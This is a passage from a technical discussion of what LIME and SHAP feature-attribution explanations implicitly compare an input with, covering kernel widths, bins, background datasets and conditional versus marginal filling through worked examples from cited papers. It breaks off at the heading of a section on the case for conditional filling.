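Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier paper *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) studied a simplified LIME that weights perturbations by the distance between the actual values instead of counting the bins that differ. One of the test models, 10·x(1) − 10·x(2), uses only two of its ten features. With a kernel width of 1, LIME correctly gave the eight unused features coefficients of about zero. It gave the two used features 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x(2) became zero while that of x(1) stayed non-zero.

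The reason is again that LIME compares the inside of a bin with the outside. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is proportional to the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the case's bin and its weighted average outside. Changing the kernel width moves the centre of the weighted values, which lies somewhere between the training mean and the case. If the centre falls exactly in the middle of the bin, the two averages are equal, and the feature drops out of the explanation however strongly the model depends on it.

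With the package's own weights, changing the width cannot bring LIME's coefficients for a linear model close to zero, but changing the number of bins can. Garreau and von Luxburg took a linear model with ten features, whose training values were spread evenly from −10 to 10, and used LIME to explain a case near the centre. With four bins, the coefficients were clearly different from zero. With five, all ten were close to zero, because the case now lay in the middle bin and the two bins above it balanced the two below. The width still matters for models with interactions. On a model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign when they varied the width.

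They consider this cancellation undesirable, since a feature should not disappear because of how LIME divides its range. But zero is sometimes the right answer. If someone asks why an applicant's score differs from a typical score, and her income is typical, then by Lipton's difference condition income explains nothing. The problem is that the user doesn't know this was the question, and that the answer changes with the number of bins, which has nothing to do with the applicant or the model.

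For images, the choice of fill can have the same effect. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a patch may get a coefficient near zero if it resembles its replacement, even if it is important for the prediction. A patch of uniformly blue sky is almost identical to its average colour, which is LIME's default fill, so replacing it barely changes the image. If a classifier recognised aeroplanes by the blue around them, the default fill would hide this, while a black fill could reveal it.

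### Why the coefficients have no fixed total

LIME's coefficients add up to the fitted linear model's prediction for the original input minus its prediction with every feature off, which is the intercept. Shapley values instead divide up a difference between the classifier's own scores. The linear model's two predictions can differ from the classifier's scores for the same inputs, because LIME fits the model to all the perturbations together and does not require it to match the classifier on any particular one.

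In the equally weighted "not good" example, the linear model gives the empty text 0.675 (its intercept) and "not good" 0.275, while the classifier gives them 0.5 and 0.1. Both predictions are too high by 0.175, so the errors cancel when one is subtracted from the other, and the coefficients still sum to the true difference of −0.40. This always happens with two features and equal weights, but not otherwise. When the empty text has no weight, the intercept is 1.2, which is not a possible score, and the coefficients sum to −1.10.

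Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple image model that makes the gap easier to see. It outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. They ran it on a handwritten digit, with black as the fill. If the shape extends over m patches, each patch gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(m−1), because when one patch is on, the other m − 1 are all on with probability 1/2^(m−1). For a shape in four patches, the coefficients are about 0.125 each and sum to 0.5, even though the score falls from 1 to 0 if any one patch goes dark. For eight patches, they are about 0.008 each and sum to 0.06, so a reader could easily conclude that the shape hardly matters.

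For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg give a more general reason why the total cannot be right. All cases in the same combination of bins share one linear model, and so one predicted score, but the classifier usually gives them different scores. In their earlier simplified setting, they explained the two-feature model's prediction for the same case 100 times. The linear model missed the true prediction by roughly the same amount each time, so more perturbations would not have removed the error.

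The package returns the linear model's coefficients, its intercept, and its prediction for the original input. Comparing that prediction with the classifier's actual score helps check the fit, but it does not identify the foil, because the intercept need not be the score of any real input.

### How local the comparison is

The "L" in LIME stands for "local" because, Ribeiro and colleagues argue, an explanation must at least reflect how the model behaves near the explained input, even if a simple formula cannot describe the model everywhere. If that neighborhood were small, the foil would be "an input much like this one", but the package's defaults make the neighborhood much larger.

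For tables, LIME samples each feature independently of the case and of the other features. It picks one of the feature's bins at random, with equal probability, and then draws a value from that bin. The case affects only which features count as on, and through them the weights. A package setting called "sample_around_instance" centres the draws on the case when the bins are off, but that setting is off by default.

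These weights have very little effect, and none for additive models. With ten features and four bins, a perturbation matches the case (falls in the same bin) on an average of 2.5 features. With the documented kernel width and the formula above, a row that matches on no features still gets 41% of the weight of a row that matches on all ten. The weighting therefore raises the average number of matching features from 2.5 to only about 2.7. (Garreau and von Luxburg give a slightly different default width, the square root of 0.75 times the number of features, which would raise it to 2.6.) The foil is therefore close to a random row put together from the whole training range.

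Image explanations are not very local either. Garreau and Mardaoui give an example of an image divided into 72 patches. LIME paints over each patch with probability ½, so nearly all the perturbed images have between 28 and 44 patches painted over. An image with half its patches painted over gets about half the weight of the original. An image with only one painted over would get almost full weight, but LIME is extremely unlikely to generate one. Garreau and Mardaoui also found that for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch. Integrated gradients add up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference image to the actual one, so they too reflect the model's behaviour far from the explained image.

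LIME comes closest to comparing an input with similar inputs when the input is text. In the procedure Ribeiro and colleagues describe, LIME chooses at random how many words to keep, with every number equally likely. About a tenth of the perturbations of a long review are therefore missing at most a tenth of its words, and the kernel gives these the most weight.

Narrowing the kernel soon breaks the method. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) explained a random forest's predictions on wine data with LIME's binning turned off. At a kernel width of 0.1, all the coefficients for one wine were zero, because almost all the weight had gone to the wine itself and a linear model fitted to a single point can only be a constant. Between widths of 0.75 and 100, the ranking of the features changed. Binary features also limit how close a perturbation can come to the input, since the smallest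 possible step is a whole word, patch or bin.

A suitable width depends on how the software measures distance. Another implementation, by DEEL, has a default of 45, and DEEL warns that users must adapt it to the size of their inputs or all the weights may be close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels and are satisfied with the package's default, because a wide kernel avoids the range where coefficients vanish or change sign erratically. Their advice is good for getting stable coefficients, but a wide kernel gives up most of the locality.

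### s-LIME

The alternative is to sample near the case. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood* mentions that Laugel and colleagues argued in 2018 for doing this instead of sampling widely and weighting afterwards. Gaudel and colleagues based their version, s-LIME, on the same idea. It allows features to be partly switched off, rather than only fully on or off, and gives every perturbation equal weight, so the width now determines how far the perturbations are from the original.

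In an image, s-LIME gives each patch a random brightness level between 1 − σ and 1, where 1 is the original patch and 0 is black. With σ = 0.1, no patch loses more than a tenth of its brightness. In a table, it adds a small random amount to each of the input's values. It has no version for text because a word cannot be partly deleted.

As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature begins to change. This removes the reference input for tables but not for images, because the patches still fade towards black. A patch that is already black gets a coefficient of zero, as it would in LIME with a black fill.

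Gaudel and colleagues compared s-LIME with LIME on images, time series and tables, using the kernel width that gave each method the best average fit. They measured fit by R², which is 1 if the linear model reproduces the classifier's scores perfectly and 0 if it does no better than a constant. For one neural network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was 0.84 for s-LIME and 0.55 for LIME. For another on handwritten digits, it was 0.56 for s-LIME and 0.57 for LIME. Some improvement is expected because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. A better test is whether an explanation includes the features the model uses. For a logistic regression on the COMPAS criminal-justice data, s-LIME's explanations included all of these features, while LIME's included 52% on average.

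Decision trees and random forests did not benefit in the same way. Their scores are constant within regions and jump between them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a very local s-LIME explanation is empty. Gaudel and colleagues suggest using a larger σ or a rule-based explanation in such cases.

Their case for s-LIME is that a gradient has a definite meaning without a reference input. For a refused applicant, though, the gradient only shows which small changes would raise her score fastest. Small changes rarely turn a refusal into an approval, so the gradient may not explain why the classifier refused her rather than approving her. If her score is far below the threshold and barely responds to small changes in any feature, every coefficient will be close to zero, even though there were clear grounds for the refusal.

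## What SHAP compares an input with

LIME's coefficients have no fixed total, but SHAP's attributions add up to f(x) − v(∅), where f(x) is the classifier's score for the explained input x and v(∅) is the value of the empty coalition, in which every feature is absent. Because the empty coalition contains nothing of x, v(∅) is the same for every input. SHAP sets it to E(f(x)), the classifier's average score over a background dataset. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the attributions explain why the score is f(x) rather than E(f(x)).

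The simplest case is a linear model, whose score is a constant plus a term β(j)·x(j) for each feature. With marginal filling, SHAP gives feature j the attribution

```
φ(j)  =  β(j) · [ x(j) − average of x(j) over the background ]
```

so a feature with an average value gets nothing, however large its coefficient. This is Lipton's difference condition with the average as the comparison. The loan classifier with four income bins works in a similar way. SHAP gives an applicant in the third bin +0.05, which is her bin's 0.50 minus the overall average of 0.45, while LIME gave her +0.07 because it left her own bin out of the average.

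According to SHAP's documentation, the package stores the average score under the name "expected_value". Users can therefore look up the outcome foil as a number, but they cannot tell from it which cases were averaged.

### One comparison for each background row

Merrick and Taly (2019), in a paper that is also called *The Explanation Game*, proved that the comparison with an average can be taken apart into comparisons with single reference inputs. For marginal filling, the procedure is:

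1. Take one reference input r from the background.
2. For every coalition S, build the composite input that has the explained input's values on S and r's values elsewhere, and record its score.
3. Compute the Shapley values from these scores. They add up to f(x) − f(r).
4. Repeat this for every reference input, and average the results, weighting each reference by its probability p(r).

In symbols, if φ(j, r) is the attribution of feature j against the single reference r,

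```
φ(j)  =  sum over r of  p(r) · φ(j, r)
```

Under marginal filling, v(S) is a weighted average of the scores that the single references give for S. By the additivity axiom, the Shapley values of v are then the same weighted average of the single-reference Shapley values. This result does not cover conditional filling, where the references that SHAP averages over change from one coalition to the next.

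SHAP's foil is therefore a population of reference inputs. Comparing the input with each reference gives a separate explanation of the difference between their scores, and the user sees only the mean of these explanations.

### A hired applicant

Merrick and Taly's example is a model that recommends applicants to a removals company. Its two features are whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter. It scores men who are good lifters 1 and everyone else 0. The question is why it recommended a man who is a good lifter.

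If the reference is a man who lifts badly, it differs from the input only in lifting, so lifting gets the whole difference of 1. If the reference is a woman who lifts badly, both features differ. Changing the first feature leaves the score at 0, and changing the second raises it to 1. Each feature is changed second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets ½.

| Reference applicant | Share of applicants | Score | "Male" | "Good lifter" |
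|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, bad lifter | 0.1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Woman, good lifter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Man, bad lifter | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted averages are

```
"male":         0.1 · ½  +  0 · 1  +  0.4 · 0  +  0.5 · 0  =  0.05
"good lifter":  0.1 · ½  +  0 · 0  +  0.4 · 1  +  0.5 · 0  =  0.45
```

and they add up to 0.5, the applicant's score of 1 minus the average score of 0.5. Half of the weight falls on men who lift well. They are identical to the explained applicant, so these comparisons contribute nothing.

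The model treats its two features alike, and the applicant has the same value on both, yet lifting gets nine times as much credit. Merrick and Taly regard this as an artefact of who applied. The result is a reasonable answer to "why was he recommended, when applicants on average score 0.5?", because nine in ten applicants are men and so being male rarely sets anyone apart. But someone who suspects the model of discrimination would draw the wrong conclusion from the 0.05 attributed to "male". They need to compare him with a woman who lifts equally well, and that comparison gives all the credit to "male". It has no weight in the average because no such woman applied.

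Merrick and Taly also consider a cruder model, which recommends every man and no woman. With the same background, "male" gets only 0.10, although nothing else affects the score. Lifting correctly gets zero. Merrick and Taly prove that marginal filling gives zero to any feature the model ignores, whatever the background. But the background affects the size of the other attributions, so a small attribution does not mean that the model depends only slightly on that feature.

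### Three backgrounds for the same applicant

The background can differ from the actual applicants. Quantitative Input Influence (QII), another method based on Shapley values, draws each absent feature separately from its own column. This breaks the link between sex and lifting and creates women who lift well. They make up 5% of references, because one reference in ten is female and half of all references lift well. A third choice is a uniform background, in which all four types of applicant are equally likely.

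| Background | Average score | "Male" | "Good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual applicants | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All four types equally likely | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With the uniform background, each feature gets 0.375. This is the sum of a quarter of the ½ from the women who lift badly and a quarter of the 1 from the reference that differs only in that feature. The attributions are now equal, as one might expect from the model's formula. Their total is also larger, because the average score is lower.

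All three rows are exact Shapley values, but each background defines a different value function, and the axioms do not determine which one to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the uniqueness result loses its meaning when methods can fill in absent features in so many ways.

The uniform background looks best in the hiring example because there are only four possible inputs and all of them are worth considering. Merrick and Taly's next example shows that it can do badly on real data. They trained a model on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and asked why it gave a low score, about 0.06, to someone with a lot of education. With a uniform background, capital gains made up nearly all of the explanation, at −0.79. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of the people in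 the data. A value drawn uniformly from the range of capital gains is almost never exactly zero, so the method had compared this person with a population in which nearly everyone had capital gains and the average score was 0.82.

### What the mean can hide

Using the actual data as the background removes the imaginary investors but leaves another problem. Merrick and Taly computed the income model's attributions against one reference at a time, then used k-means clustering to group references that gave similar attributions. The table gives the mean attributions for the two whole backgrounds and for each group.

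| References | Average score | Relationship | Capital gain | Education | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.82 | 0.01 | −0.79 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Actual data | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.00 |
| 55.3% of the data | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 28.0% of the data | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| 10.2% of the data | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
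| 4.4% of the data | 0.99 | −0.04 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 2.1% of the data | 0.67 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.03 |

More than half of the references have low scores themselves, so comparing the person with them explains almost nothing and pulls every mean towards zero. Education has a mean of only −0.01, even though it raised the score relative to 28% of the references and lowered it relative to each of the three smallest groups, in one case by 0.47. The capital-gains effect that dominated with the uniform background also exists in the real data, but only for 4.4% of the references, so it barely affects the mean.

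A model of bicycle rentals gave a more extreme example of cancellation. (It predicts a number instead of a class, but the arithmetic is the same.) For one randomly chosen hour, the model predicted 210 rentals. Averaged over the data, temperature contributed 47, humidity 7, the hour of the day 3, the season 2 and whether it was a working day 1. The hour of the day had the largest attribution of the five features in over 60% of the comparisons with a single reference, although its average contribution makes it look almost irrelevant. Presumably it raised the prediction relative to the middle of the night and lowered it relative to the rush hour, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

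The mean of 3 is still correct in that the time of day explains little of the gap between 210 rentals and the average prediction. But people usually read a SHAP chart as a ranking of what mattered to the model, and the mean is misleading for that purpose. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the single comparisons before relying on their mean, and using clusters if the spread is large.

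The spread also determines how far the mean depends on which references happen to be in the sample. With N references, the usual 95% confidence interval is

```
mean  ±  1.96 · (standard deviation of the single-reference attributions) / √N
```

With 100 random references, Merrick and Taly got −10 for the hour, with an interval from −36 to 15, which implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals across the references. With the whole test set as the background, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. For the working-day feature, the 100 references gave 8, while the whole test set gave an interval of 0.6 to 2.0, so the smaller sample would have made the feature look more important.

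### The background that the software uses

A hundred references is a common number because it is the SHAP package's default limit. According to SHAP's documentation, the package's standard component for filling in tabular data, Independent, draws a random sample of 100 rows from the user's background dataset if the dataset has more than that. Users can raise the limit. Since version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, the package logs a message when it takes such a sample, according to SHAP's *Release notes*. Many users will still not notice, because the message has the level "INFO", which Python does not display by default.

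Other parts of the package make different choices:

| Tool | Background if the user changes nothing else |
|---|---|
| Independent (tabular filling) | At most 100 rows, sampled from the user's data |
| KernelExplainer | No default: the user must supply the data |
| TreeExplainer, with data | The user's data, with marginal filling |
| TreeExplainer, without data | Counts of training examples recorded in the trees |

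KernelExplainer's documentation suggests using the whole training set as the background for small problems, and either a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. Similar advice also appears in software built on KernelExplainer. In *Shapley Additive Explanations*, a tutorial for the explanation package InterpretML, a background of 455 rows triggers a warning about slow run times and a suggestion to sample or cluster the data.

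A larger background takes longer to run because the model has to score every composite input for every background row. But SHAP compares the input with something different depending on whether the background is a single reference, a sample or a set of cluster centres, and the warning mentions only the time these options save.

TreeExplainer, the version for decision trees and ensembles of trees, handles absent features differently depending on whether the user supplies a background. Since version 0.47, its default setting has been "auto", which, according to SHAP's documentation, means marginal filling if the user passes in data. If not, the explainer follows the branches of the trees and weights them by the number of training examples that took each path, so the user chooses no reference inputs. Kumar and colleagues class this second procedure with the conditional methods. Sundararajan and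 Najmi found its assumptions unclear and asked Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors, who told them that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

The average also depends on the units of the score. For a two-class model built with XGBoost, a package for tree ensembles, TreeExplainer explains the log-odds unless the user asks for probabilities. Suppose the background has two rows, with predicted probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. The average probability is 0.3, but the average of the log-odds corresponds to a probability of 0.25. An applicant with a probability of 0.28 would be below the average probability but above the average log-odds, so the attributions would have a negative sum in probabilities and a positive sum in log-odds.

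Software outside the SHAP package can have a different default. In ModelOriented's R package kernelshap, if the user supplies no background, the program uses up to 200 rows from the cases being explained, provided there are at least 50. An analyst who explains only the refused applications would then compare each refusal with other refusals, and the reasons they share would largely cancel out.

### How much the explanation changes between runs

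In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much attributions change when the background is redrawn. They drew five backgrounds of 100 rows, keeping the trained model and the explained case the same, and called the resulting disagreement "explanation multiplicity". Their opening example is a loan refusal that the model predicted with high confidence. In one run, the top reasons were the credit amount, the existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while in another they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

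That case is extreme. For a neural network on two small datasets, one about credit and one about diabetes, the feature that ranked first on average also ranked first in about 96–97% of individual runs. On a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, the same kind of network was much less consistent, and two runs ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. The attributions themselves hardly changed between runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features had nearly equal attributions, so small changes could reorder them. Confident predictions did not always have stable rankings, and on this dataset several models' explanations were less stable for confident predictions than for doubtful ones.

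Some of the disagreement may come from the coalitions rather than the background, because KernelSHAP can also sample coalitions at random, and the experiment could not fully control this. The small credit dataset has 16 features, and the program could score only a fraction of their coalitions. Give Me Some Credit has 10 features, and the limit of 1,024 coalitions covers all of their combinations, so the choice of background rows is the most likely cause of the disagreement there. A full run on Give Me Some Credit, explaining 9,000 cases with 100 background rows each, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, which shows why people settle for small samples.

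Clustering made the results more stable but less like those obtained with the full data. Hwang and colleagues built k-means backgrounds from 100 cluster centres, rounding each value to the nearest one that occurs in its column, so a row need not describe a real borrower. They compared the top three features from each background with the top three from the full training data, and counted a disagreement when the two lists differed by more than a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the lists disagreed in 89% of comparisons with k-means, 6% with random samples of the same size, and 16% with real rows chosen to resemble the whole dataset.

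Hwang and colleagues do not call the k-means results errors. The cluster centres define a different background distribution, and therefore different Shapley values. The runs agree because they all use nearly the same artificial rows. Someone who wants to know how an applicant differs from the borrowers in the data would do better to repeat the calculation with several random samples, even though the results vary more. Repetition only addresses the variation that comes from sampling different rows, so the attributions can be stable and still rest on a comparison the user did not want.

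### Whether an average can be a foil

Kumar and colleagues doubt that the average prediction is a sensible foil. People ask why something happened when they expected something else, but there may be no possible input with the average score. For example, the hiring model's average is 0.5, but it only outputs 0 or 1, so nobody who understood the model would have expected 0.5 for any applicant.

One reply draws on Merrick and Taly's decomposition. Under marginal filling, SHAP compares the input with real applicants who have real scores, and 0.5 is only the mean of those scores. Kumar and colleagues accept that this changes the question to "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", but point out that someone must then specify the references, and that the composite inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. The reply is also weaker in practice, because the software displays the mean and not the separate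 comparisons. In the hiring example, half of the references were also recommended, and people who ask why a man was recommended are not comparing him with others who were.

Sundararajan and Najmi are more favourable to references that the user chooses. They think a single reference can express the context of the question, such as which of an applicant's characteristics can change. They concede that choosing a reference and keeping it in mind is extra work, and that sometimes no reference is clearly better than another. In that case they suggest averaging over many, which is a defensible way to avoid choosing.

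### Averaging over coalitions

Even with a single reference, an attribution is an average over all the orders in which features can be added. Kumar and colleagues note that each step in each order could be read as a separate contrastive explanation, but they see no reason to think the average summarizes them well. People prefer some contrasts to others.

They illustrate this with an example from Lipton, by way of Miller. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. One beetle lives at that temperature and has both mutations. When asked why its wings are longer than an ordinary beetle's, people prefer to cite the temperature, because the wings would still have grown with only one of the mutations, but not at a different temperature. Shapley values must divide the credit among all three conditions. If long wings count as 1 and the reference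 beetle meets none of the conditions, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. The temperature gets 2/3 because it comes after at least one mutation in four of the six orders in which the conditions can be added.

The division gives the temperature by far the most credit, so it conflicts less with people's preference than Kumar and colleagues suggest. But leaving the mutations out would require a different reference, such as a beetle with both mutations that lived at another temperature.

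The fractions are harder to interpret. In the hiring example, comparing the recommended man with a woman who lifts badly gave each feature ½. The ½ for lifting ability is the average of two effects. The man's score would fall by 1 if he lost the ability, and the woman's would not change if she gained it. No single change to either applicant would change the score by ½.

Kumar and colleagues give a more general case. Suppose the score is the product of independent features that each average zero. Every coalition except the full one then has a value of zero, so every feature gets an equal share of the score. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the score is 1 and each gets 0.5. But adding 0.1 to the small feature would raise the score to 2, while adding 0.1 to the large one would raise it only to 1.01.

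Defenders of the Shapley value can answer that the credit for a joint effect has to be assigned somehow, and that an equal split follows from the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi strengthened this argument for the case of a single reference. They showed that the Shapley method is the only one that meets a list of conditions stated in terms of the model itself. Two of these conditions are that changing a feature's units must not alter its attribution and that, if raising a feature can only raise the score, raising it must not lower its attribution.

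The same paper weakens the answer, however, because replacing one condition in the list makes integrated gradients the only method that satisfies it. The new condition requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the score depends only on their sum and the reference is zero. For the cube of x(1) + x(2), with the values 5 and 1 and a reference of zero for both, the total to divide is 216. The Shapley method gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients give 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the values. Both methods use the same fact, outcome foil and reference input. They differ only in the intermediate inputs they use between the reference and the actual values, which users seldom specify when they ask a why-question.

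### What a change would do

A person with a disappointing score often wants to know how to improve it, and a positive attribution can look like advice to do more of the same. Kumar and colleagues use a one-feature example to show why this reading is unsafe. Let the score be f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0, so someone with x = 1, whose score is 2, gets an attribution of +2. Her score is the highest the model can give, and any change in x would lower it. Yet she may think that raising x would help, because the attribution is positive and she knows that her x is above average.

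The next table adds two invented models with the same score at x = 1 and the same average.

| Score | At x = 1 | Average | Attribution | At x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2 | 0 | +2 | 2.20 |
| 2 − (x − 1)² | 2 | 0 | +2 | 1.99 |
| 2 + 2x − 2x² | 2 | 0 | +2 | 1.78 |

The attribution is the same for all three models, although a small increase in x raises the score in one, barely changes it in another and clearly lowers it in the third. With only one feature, there are no coalitions to average over and no sampling error, so neither can explain the identical attributions. SHAP divides the difference between the score and the average score among the features, and that difference does not depend on the model's slope at x = 1.

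The same three models show why a single average row cannot replace a background dataset. If the reference is x = 0, the mean of the feature, the attributions become +2, +1 and 0. As Sundararajan and Najmi note, comparing with the average row and comparing with the dataset give the same attributions for a linear model when the features are independent, but the score for an average input is not generally the average of the scores.

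Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every attribution method that is linear in the model and whose attributions add up to the difference from the reference, including SHAP and integrated gradients. If the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are, using such attributions to infer how a model responds to changes near the input can be no better than random guessing. The result concerns what the attributions guarantee and doesn't establish how often they mislead on models people train in practice. For a model known to be linear, the sign of the response is easy to recover.

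SHAP can be defended against these results because they test it on a task it was not designed for. The attribution of +2 correctly explains why the score is 2 rather than the average of 0, and Kumar and colleagues themselves mention other methods that search directly for changes leading to a better outcome. This defence is fair as far as the mathematics goes, but it means that a refused applicant cannot use her SHAP values as a list of things to change, even if the background consists entirely of approved applicants. Her income's attribution would still be an average over many composite inputs, and only one of the changes in that average alters her income while keeping the rest of her application the same. Entering a higher income and running the model again is a simpler way to find out what effect it would have.

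## Whether the altered inputs must be realistic

Even when every reference input is a real applicant, most of the inputs SHAP gives the model combine features from two people, and some of these combinations are impossible. Some researchers think this makes the explanation unreliable, so they fill in absent features only with values that fit the ones they keep. Others reply that restricting the values this way gives features credit for information the model never used. The dispute is mostly about tabular data, where columns are often related.

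### Realistic references and realistic composites

One can require only that each reference input be a real or possible case, or also require this of every composite input. A background of real cases meets the first requirement but usually not the second.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the gap with a dataset in which one feature is always the product of two others. Loan records can have this structure, since the total repayment is the monthly instalment times the number of months. In the invented example below, the explained loan and the reference loan are both possible.

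| Features kept from the explained loan | Instalment | Months | Total repayment | Instalment × months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 100 | 12 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Instalment | 200 | 12 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Months | 100 | 30 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Total | 100 | 12 | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Instalment, months | 200 | 30 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Instalment, total | 200 | 12 | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| Months, total | 100 | 30 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
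| All (the explained loan) | 200 | 30 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The last two columns agree only in the top and bottom rows, so all six composites are impossible. SHAP passes through two of them whichever order it adds the features in, so no step compares two possible loans.

LIME's default sampling for tables meets neither demand, because it draws every column separately and can combine values that never occur together.

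### Two value functions

Realistic composites require a different value function. Let f be the model's score, x the explained input and r a reference input from the background distribution. The two ways of filling in absent features are

```
marginal:      v(S) = average of f(x's values on S, r's values elsewhere)
                      over all references r

conditional:   v(S) = average of f(r)
                      over the references r that match x on S
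```

As S grows, conditional filling discards the references that disagree with x on the features in S and averages the scores of the rest, so it never builds a composite from two conflicting cases.

If S is empty, both formulas give the average score, and if S contains every feature, both give f(x). The attributions therefore have the same total and the same outcome foil under either filling. They differ only in how the total is divided among the features, and they are identical if the features are statistically independent.

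Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, their KernelSHAP estimator approximates them with marginal filling, which they justify by assuming that the features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the definition itself was wrong and that SHAP should use marginal filling, as KernelSHAP already did.

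The two sides mean different things by an absent feature. For Aas and colleagues, it is a feature whose value is unknown, and v(S) should be the best guess at the model's score from the known values. The conditional average is the best guess in the sense that it minimises the expected squared error. For Janzing and colleagues, an absent feature is one that has not been set to the applicant's value, and v(S) should measure the effect of setting the others.

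### A model that depends only on sex

The hiring model that recommends every man and no woman shows the difference. As before, a tenth of the applicants are women, none of whom lift well, and the applicant whose prediction is being explained is a man who lifts well.

| Features kept | Conditional filling | Marginal filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Male | 1 | 1 |
| Good lifter | 1 | 0.9 |
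| Both | 1 | 1 |

The fillings differ only in the third row. Under conditional filling, keeping "good lifter" leaves only the applicants who lift well, who are all men, so the average score is 1. Marginal filling gives everybody the lifting ability but leaves their sex unchanged. A tenth of the applicants are still women, so the average remains 0.9.

Averaging over the two orders gives the attributions:

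```
conditional   "male":         ½ · (1 − 0.9)   + ½ · (1 − 1)     =  0.05
              "good lifter":  ½ · (1 − 0.9)   + ½ · (1 − 1)     =  0.05

marginal      "male":         ½ · (1 − 0.9)   + ½ · (1 − 0.9)   =  0.10
              "good lifter":  ½ · (0.9 − 0.9) + ½ · (1 − 1)     =  0
```

Merrick and Taly consider the conditional result misleading because it suggests that a model relying solely on sex uses sex and lifting ability equally. But marginal filling relies on an input describing a woman who lifts well, and no such applicant occurs in the data. Only this input shows that lifting ability makes no difference to the prediction, so anyone who rejects all unrealistic inputs must reject it too.

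### The case for marginal filling

Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Income and savings may be connected in the world, but within the program each number is a separate cause of the output. To learn one number's effect, one should set it and let the others vary as they usually do. In causal inference, this is called an intervention, as opposed to an observation. Observing that an applicant lifts well is evidence that he is a man, but typing "good lifter" into a form does not change the entry for sex. Marginal filling gives the result of this intervention without requiring a theory of how the characteristics affect each other outside the program.

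Conditional filling, unlike marginal filling, can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. It satisfies the null-player axiom only for its own value function, and an ignored feature can change that function's value, v(S), by providing information about the other features. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional filling gave all ten non-zero attributions. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model depends on a feature it was required to ignore.

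The size and sign of an attribution can also mislead. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model with the score 100·x + y and three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Since y is 0 or 1, it can never change the score by more than 1. The attributions of y work out as follows:

| Explained input | Score | Conditional filling | Marginal filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 0 | 100 | +16.1 | −0.67 |
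| x = 1, y = 1 | 101 | −7.9 | +0.33 |

Raising y from 0 to 1 raises the score, but under conditional filling it lowers y's attribution from +16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so y = 0 is evidence of a high score, while y = 1 makes x = 1 less certain.

Conditional filling also fails when values are rare. If no one else in the data shares any of an applicant's values, fixing any one of them leaves only the applicant herself as a reference. The first feature fixed then receives the whole difference between her prediction and the average prediction, and averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model is. Sundararajan and Najmi produced this result on the diabetes data by adding a tiny amount of noise to the values. One remedy is to count nearby values as matches, but the attributions then depend on how near the values must be, which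 the question doesn't determine.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the fillings experimentally, using linear models on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human activity. Marginal filling came closer to the correct attributions, but this is weak evidence in its favor. They defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and marginal filling gives that value for any linear model. A linear model also continues in a straight line beyond its training data, so unrealistic composites can do little harm.

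### The case for conditional filling

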